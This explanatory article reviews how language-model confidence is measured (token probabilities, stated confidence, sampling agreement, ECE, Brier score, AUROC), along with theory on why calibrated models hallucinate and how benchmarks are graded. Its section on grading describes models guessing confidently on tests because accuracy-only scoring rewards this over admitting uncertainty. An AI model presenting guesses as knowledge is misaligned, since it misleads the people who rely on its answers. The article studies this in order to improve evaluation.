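# Whether a language model's confidence shows that its answer is correct

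## What model confidence is and how its reliability is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then adds one of them to the text. Every answer therefore comes with numbers that look like degrees of certainty. A user can also get such numbers by asking the model how sure it is, or by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Researchers call all of these "confidence", meaning a number that ought to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

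A model's confidence matters in practice because a fluent wrong answer reads just like a fluent right one, and software that acts on a model's output without human review needs some signal for when to stop. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one of them gives low confidence to the 10% it gets wrong, people can check just those answers, whereas they would have to check everything from the other. Checking only low-confidence answers misses confident errors, which are wrong answers to which the model gives high confidence.

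Developers publish little about how reliable their models' confidence is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no measurement of whether confidence matches accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from academic groups, which largely study open models of modest size, whose probabilities anyone can read.

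### From scores to token probabilities

The last layer of the network puts out one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that is 1 by default. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at temperature 1, and about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at temperature 2. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model appears much less confident at temperature 2, even though the scores haven't changed. So the ranking that a confidence score produces and the size of the number need separate checks.

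A token probability is the probability the model gives to a token, given the text before it. That text includes the user's prompt, so rewording the prompt can change the token probability of an answer even if the answer stays the same.

### One number for a whole answer

Most answers run over several tokens, and someone has to decide how to combine them. The textbook way is to multiply. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the sequence probability is

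$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

Here $q_1$ is the token probability of the first token, given the question, and each later $q$ is that of the next token, given the question and the tokens already written. The product shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. The usual fix is to take the $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities and brings this answer back to 0.95. Some studies use the ordinary average instead, which is less sensitive to a single low-probability token. An answer with token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.20 and 0.99 has a product of 0.19, a geometric mean of 0.66 and an ordinary average of 0.79. If the 0.20 token is the surname or the year, the average obscures the low probability of the part of the answer that matters most.

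Correcting for length does not always help. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that it reduces length bias, but the corrected scores still match output quality poorly. *TokUR* (2025) reports that the correction made results worse on maths problems. Length alone, with shorter solutions counted as more confident, was competitive at identifying wrong solutions on these problems, so dividing by length removed useful information.

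A confidence score based on token probabilities also depends on which tokens are counted. A model that solves a maths problem writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. If the reasoning is wrong, the model may still give the resulting wrong answer a probability close to 1. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* to distinguish the sequence probability, which is the chance that the model writes this exact text, from the chance that the answer is correct, which is what a reader wants to know.

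In multiple-choice tests, researchers often measure confidence from the first token alone, which should be the letter of the chosen option. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw probability of that letter from its share of the total probability of all the option letters. If "B" has a probability of 0.45, the other letters have 0.05 between them, and openings such as "The" have the remaining 0.50, the confidence is 0.45 by the first definition and 0.90 by the second. The first token can also look like a choice when it isn't one. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and not the chosen option.

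*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measures confidence in short free-text answers by how concentrated the model's probability is among the 100 most likely candidates for the first token that carries content. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if the probability is spread evenly.

### Stated confidence and sampling agreement

Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a model gives when asked, in words or as a number. It can be obtained without access to token probabilities, so it is the natural choice for commercial chatbots. But the model generates "90%" the same way it generates any other text, so that figure may not match the token probabilities of the answer.

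Models' stated confidence figures also tend to cluster at a few high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses per maths question from each of three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. The wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. A hybrid method avoids the written number by showing the model its own answer, asking whether the answer is true, and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

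Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to one question that say the same thing. Gabriel and Wang, for instance, drew ten extra answers per question with some randomness and counted how many matched the model's main answer. Matching answers by spelling is crude because it can separate answers that mean the same thing. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them because they are different strings. Many studies therefore use a second model to group answers by meaning. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers scatter over such groups, also uses this step.

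Measuring confidence by agreement takes more computation, since the model has to answer many times, and ten samples can only give confidence in steps of a tenth. It also relies on wrong answers differing from one another. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer. That answer then gets as high an agreement score as a right one would.

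### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores, whatever their source, can be tested for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Concern about calibration predates chatbots. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the large image classifiers of the time were more confident than accurate, but a much smaller, older network was not.

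The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the $N$ answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence (ten bins of equal width is common), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

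$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and the best possible value is zero. The value depends somewhat on how the analyst chooses the bins, and it does not reflect errors that cancel out within a bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on the choice of confidence score. Ma and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a hard set of maths problems, of which it solved 35%. The ECE was 0.320 when the score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole text, and 0.615 when it was the geometric mean over the final answer alone.

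A low ECE can also carry almost no information. In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B-Thinking solved 95.8% of an easier set, and its final-answer tokens had an ECE of 0.042. On the hard set it solved 81.0%, with an ECE of 0.190. Each ECE equals the model's error rate on that set, as it would if the model had a confidence of 1 in every answer. The low ECE on the easier set therefore probably reflects little more than how easy the questions were for this model.

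The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected score is lowest when each confidence equals the true chance of being right, so giving the overall accuracy every time is not optimal when some answers are more likely to be right than others. However, the Brier score combines several quantities, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are to begin with). A better Brier score alone does not show which of them improved.

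For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

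where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none. Below 0.5 the ranking is inverted, and the wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order does not affect it. For that reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for stated confidence, whose scale is often inaccurate, and for sampling agreement, which changes in coarse steps. AUROC can also be used to compare different kinds of scores. Gabriel and Wang measured an average AUROC of 0.820 for their first-token score, 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence across two sets of trivia questions and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Those figures do not measure whether answers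 with a stated confidence of 90% are correct nine times in ten.

### A worked example

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 900 of the answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 100 a confidence of 0.60.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 855 | 45 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 85 | 8.5% |

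The ECE is 0, since accuracy equals confidence in both groups. The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 915 × 85 = 77,775 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 855 × 40 = 34,200 of them. The two are tied in 855 × 45 + 60 × 40 = 40,875 pairs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (34,200 + 20,437.5) / 77,775, or about 0.70, even though the model has no calibration error.

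Confidence can become worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones without any change in the ECE. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.915, its overall accuracy, the ECE is still 0, but every correct answer ties with every wrong one and the AUROC drops to 0.5. The Brier score also worsens, but only from 0.067 to 0.078. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve.

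Conversely, a model's confidence can perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones and still be misleading. If the model put 0.99 on all 915 right answers and 0.98 on all 85 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1, but every answer with 0.98 confidence would be wrong. The ECE with ten equal bins would be only 0.07, because both values fall into the same bin.

In the table, 45 of the 85 errors are in the confident group, although an answer in that group is only one-eighth as likely to be wrong as an answer in the other. This is because the confident group is nine times as large. The statement that most of a model's mistakes were confident ones can therefore be true even if the model is perfectly calibrated, and it becomes more likely to be true as a model improves and has fewer doubtful answers. To show that confidence misleads, a study has to compare error rates, not just count confident errors.

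### Answering only above a threshold

The most common use of a confidence score is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its score is above a set threshold. Other questions can go to a person or a slower method. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses such thresholds to decide when a fact-checking system may rely on what the model has memorised and when it should search for evidence.

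The result has two measures, coverage (the share of questions the model still answers) and the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.9, the model in the example answers 90% of the questions, and its error rate falls from 8.5% to 5%. It also withholds 60 right answers. The 45 confident errors that remain have the same score as 855 right answers, so any threshold high enough to remove those errors would remove the right answers too.

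How well a threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones depends on the score's discrimination. Calibration matters for choosing the threshold, because an operator who wants at most 5% errors would like to pick it directly from the confidence scale. With labelled test questions, an operator can find a threshold that works even for a badly calibrated score, but it may stop working when the system is used differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) advise setting the threshold in the same context in which the system will run.

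Studies of a model's confidence need to test separately whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones and whether it matches accuracy, so that 95 of every 100 answers given with 0.95 confidence are right.

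## What theory says a model's probabilities should mean

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Further training, to follow instructions or earn rewards, turns the base model into a post-trained model such as a chatbot. The theory starts with base models because the way developers score predictions in pretraining determines which token probabilities are best.

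Training adjusts the network to lower its average log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position, the loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 when $q$ is 0.9, 0.69 when $q$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01.

Suppose a certain phrase occurs in many passages. In 70% of them the next word is "north", in the other 30% it is "south", and nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. If a model gives "north" a probability of $q$ and "south" the remainder, its average loss is

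$$L(q) = -0.7\,\ln q \;-\; 0.3\,\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. "North" is the better guess, but giving it a probability near 1 results in a high loss, so training pushes the probability towards 0.7.

That figure depends on what information the network can extract from the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with trigram models, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. One sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" and another is the same with "He". A trigram model can use only "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, its best prediction is 0.5 each for "her" and "his", and it will be wrong half the time. A modern network uses the pronoun and can put nearly all the probability on the right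 word. Both models are calibrated, but only the modern network's probabilities are useful for choosing between "her" and "his".

So log loss gives a reason to expect a model to be calibrated on average over text like its training text, but not to expect its answers to be true. If 70% of the passages on a subject repeat a myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 0.7. Even a perfectly calibrated model also makes some confident errors, and calibration doesn't show which answers those are.

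### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

The pressure towards calibration also produces errors. Kalai and Vempala proved a first version of this claim in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), where "hallucinate" means to produce a plausible falsehood. Their version included neither prompts nor the option of answering "I don't know". The 2025 paper, by three OpenAI researchers and Vempala, adds both and derives the result from the more familiar problem of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

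Every plausible text belongs either to a set $V$ of valid texts or to a set $E$ of errors. The training text is assumed to contain no errors. The error rate of the base model, $\text{err}$, is the total probability the model gives to texts in $E$.

Now imagine a test. Half of its items are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the source of the training text, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Call the share of wrong classifications $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

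$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. An error misclassified as valid has a probability above $1/|E|$ in the model's output but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Valid texts below the threshold are misclassified as errors, and calibration connects them to $\text{err}$. If the model is calibrated, texts below the threshold make up about the same share of its output as of the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that share, since there are $|V|$ of them with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest must be errors.

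The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does. If the gap is not zero, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant, then rescaling everything to add up to 1, would lower the loss. The gap equals the slope of the loss under that change, so training should keep it small. This is a weak form of calibration, because it concerns a single threshold and even a model that gives every text the same probability satisfies it.

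Suppose the only question asks for the birthday of a person who doesn't appear in the training text, and texts of this kind always state a date. A base model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. With the right date and "I don't know" as the two valid replies, the bound is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

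The model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know." All of its output would then lie above the threshold and none of the training text would, so $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that every language model must hallucinate. A system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly. In this theorem, "calibrated" means imitating the training text well in one respect. A model that declines unfamiliar questions can fail that requirement and still have accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

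### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often unfamiliar facts come up using Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthday is not in the training text. The model may well have memorised those 200 birthdays, which are counted only to estimate how many others it has never seen.

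The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern links one person's birthday to another's. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $\text{sr}$ the share of facts that appear once (the singleton rate), and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

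The third term accounts for chance variation in which facts the training text includes, and it is small only when $N$ is large. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and $\delta = 0$, the bound is about 18% for a hundred million examples, 8% for a million, and below zero for ten thousand.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, apart from a similar allowance for chance. It memorises every fact in the training text and, when it answers a question about anything else, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Each of its wrong birthdays has a probability of 1/365, so anyone looking at the token probabilities could spot them immediately. The theorem shows that a calibrated base model will make errors, but it gives no reason to expect confident ones. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open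 model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so checking whether repeated samples agreed would have caught the error.

High confidence in a wrong answer needs some other cause. One is errors in the training text, as with the myth above. Another is a spurious association, a statistical link that does not settle the fact, such as one between surname and birthplace. This report covers the theorem on spurious associations with the experiments on planted ones. A network can also be badly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Such models process tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters, and a related model that spells the word out first gets the count right.

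The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), discusses invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. Most books and articles are mentioned several times online, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented them. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets a minimum, but it means the theorem doesn't account for the whole problem.

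Later work has mostly extended the bound. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations in which Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was novel, and hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are, the 2024 version's error term grows with the training text until the bound guarantees nothing, which might suggest that enough data could remove hallucination. The paper replaces this bound with one based on how often a model goes beyond its training text, and proves that the model must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however large that text is.

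*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) lists several different theories. Some start from the limits of computation, and others treat a model as a lossy compression of what it has read. On the compression view, a model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training text.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when no answer has much probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but might still score it below an answer with factual errors.

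Their remedy is to choose a confidence level $t$, take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, give 0 for "I don't know", and state these rules in the question. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

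| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The 2026 version gives an example of how accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

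Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It gave about 6 more right answers per hundred questions and 56 more wrong ones. Roughly one in ten of these extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it had given before. GPT-5-mini had therefore tended to decline the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

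But stating a penalty did not make models cautious enough. Kalai and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with various thresholds. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

In another test, the four models answered each question twice and withheld the answer if the two disagreed. Under ordinary grading this lowered the accuracy of all four, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. But with an unannounced penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

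These results show the incentive clearly, but they are weaker evidence that it causes models to guess, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under different grading rules. Their argument is also mainly about whether a model answers, not how confident it is. A model could guess at every question and still give its guesses low probabilities, which ordinary grading neither rewards nor penalizes. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold, so tests with stated penalties are less like everyday use.

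Researchers disagree about whether calibration is the right target. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that it should become a primary goal of evaluation and training, and they treat confident hallucination as one form of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error. Calibration error therefore should not replace the error rate, but evaluations can still report both.

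### From calibrated tokens to calibrated meanings

The theorem about single facts assumes that each fact has only one wording. Real answers have many, as the Shylock example showed. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a sequence probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2, with 0.1 left for other cities. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, but the total for Paris is 0.9. Training on next tokens gives a direct reason for the 0.4 to match how often people use that wording, but it is much less obvious why the 0.9 should match the chance that the answer is right.

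Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple propose an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They group a model's possible answers by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The largest total is the model's confidence, and the model's answer counts as right if that group has the correct meaning. They estimate the total from 50 sampled answers per question, so this measure of confidence is a form of sampling agreement.

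Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its main answer on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer until they total 60% would reduce the average log loss by about 0.02. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They assume that pretraining makes any such adjustment that lowers the loss and is easy for the network to learn.

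The adjustment is easy only if the network has a good forecast, before it produces any of the answer, of how likely each meaning is to come out at the end. The network produces one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability away from Paris at the first token, when the answer might still begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The". It does not need to contain the correct answer to forecast its own. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the network had such forecasts throughout the answer, but they do not prove that training would find that addition.

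The clearest prediction is that base models should be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly. The researchers tested this in more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated. A small model can be calibrated by having low confidence and often being wrong, so this result doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

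The theory gives no reason to expect instruction-tuned models to be calibrated, because reinforcement learning and related methods do not use log loss. Many of these models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In the most informative comparison, the base Mistral-7B model and a version trained on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version trained further on preferences between responses. This result is consistent with the theory, but it covers only one family of models.

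Step-by-step reasoning should also break the mechanism, because the network usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On the maths problems, models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned first, while the same base models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On the easier set, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples disagreed with it. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident on the easier set and overconfident on the harder one. The theory does not predict the direction of the error. It implies only that tuning and reasoning *can* break calibration, so a well-calibrated chatbot would not refute it.

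A more direct test of the forecasting condition used five base models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each model, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed across different meanings. The original models tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were accurate and less so where they were poor, as with step-by-step reasoning. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it could in principle show where to distrust a model's confidence before anyone has graded its answers.

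The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The theory also allows for miscalibration within a familiar subject, because a correction for one kind of question helps only if the network can distinguish that kind from the others. If it can't, its confidence may be right on average for trivia questions but much too high for some of them.

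## Token probability and correctness on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, so researchers can use one to check whether a model assigns higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Most of these studies test post-trained models, for which log loss is no longer a reason to expect calibration.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) published an early broad comparison, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But the same probabilities often ranked answers usefully, as these six models show:

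| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, though SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate and had very different AUROCs. Plaut and colleagues also used the ranking to decide when a model should decline to answer. With only 20 labelled questions, they could choose a threshold that substantially improved the models' scores when a wrong answer lost one or two points and declining lost none.

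### When nearly all the probability goes to one option

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied up to 20 newer open models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. In their first experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Many instruction-tuned models put almost all the probability on one option, whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception.

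Models trained to reason at length before answering fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave its letter a probability near 1. The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options, their probabilities stayed more spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. This behavior varied by developer rather than by model size or design, which suggests that training methods matter. Müller and colleagues could not test this because the developers do not disclose enough about how they train their models.

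They argue that a model whose probabilities have collapsed in this way can no longer rank its answers at all, and that no rescaling can restore the ranking. That would be true if the probabilities were identical, but a calibration chart cannot show whether they are, because it groups similar probabilities into one bin and hides tiny differences that may still rank the answers. Müller and colleagues measured calibration, not AUROC, so their results are compatible with the useful rankings that Plaut and colleagues found.

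Their second experiment covered long answers. The models wrote ten responses to each prompt, for a total of 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from seven datasets. Average length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on the science test GPQA. The researchers then applied four confidence measures to the same responses.

One measure was the product of the confidence values for every token, after discounting alternatives that would not change the meaning. Because there were so many tokens, the product was close to zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and when the models judged their own answers true or false, many gave "true" a probability near 1. Only agreement among sampled answers was well calibrated, and Müller and colleagues saw no sign that repeated mistakes commonly distorted it.

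The summary measure is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, and it weights every non-empty bin equally. A handful of unusual answers can therefore affect the result as much as thousands of typical ones.

### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

A sequence probability too small to read as a chance of being right can still rank answers. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which keeps the order and avoids tiny numbers. Zenn and Geiping (2026) examined how well this order matches correctness in *When are likely answers right?*

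The study covered 14 open models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families, half base models and half post-trained. It used up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition maths), GPQA, MMLU (exam questions from three subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following explicit instructions, such as those about format).

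Zenn and Geiping also varied the decoding method, the procedure that turns token probabilities into text. Four of their eight methods work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling favours likely tokens, and the other three discard unlikely tokens before choosing. The remaining four methods favour answers with a high overall probability. Beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the likeliest, and best-of-N draws N complete answers and returns the most probable. The last two are forms of power sampling, which raises the probability of every possible answer to some power and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

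This design allowed four kinds of comparison:

| What varies | Relation between probability and correctness |
|---|---|
| The question, with model, benchmark and method fixed | Usually positive, strongest on MATH500 |
| The answer, among 32 samples for one question | Centred on zero, except on MATH500 |
| The settings of one decoding method | Accuracy falls about as often as it rises when probability increases |
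| The decoding method | Inconsistent across models and benchmarks |

To compare answers to different questions, Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. The correlation was nearly perfect for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, and smaller but positive on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. Answer length probably did not produce the pattern, since the rank correlations barely changed when they used the average log-probability per token instead.

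Average log-probability and accuracy can correlate almost perfectly across groups of answers even when probability only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose accuracy rises in equal steps from 50% in the least probable group to 68% in the most probable, and log-probability also rises in equal steps. The correlation is then exactly 1, but if probability is uninformative within each group, the AUROC is only about 0.57. When Zenn and Geiping computed rank correlations on individual answers, the correlations were smaller but followed the same pattern across benchmarks.

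On IFEval, the relation between token probability and correctness was negative for base models, often strongly so, and slightly positive for post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models were trained on little text in which someone follows instructions, or that they can't distinguish a likely continuation from one that also obeys the instruction. For example, if a prompt asks for a reply without commas, the most natural reply may well contain some. Negative relations on other tasks can have other causes.

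Across questions, the relation between token probability and correctness was generally stronger where the model was more accurate. It was also more consistently positive for post-trained models than for base models, which surprised Zenn and Geiping because base models have a reputation for better calibration. But a well-calibrated model can still be poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Also, four of the six benchmarks asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues had found that base models lose their calibration when they reason before answering.

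### Why probability can help across questions but not within one

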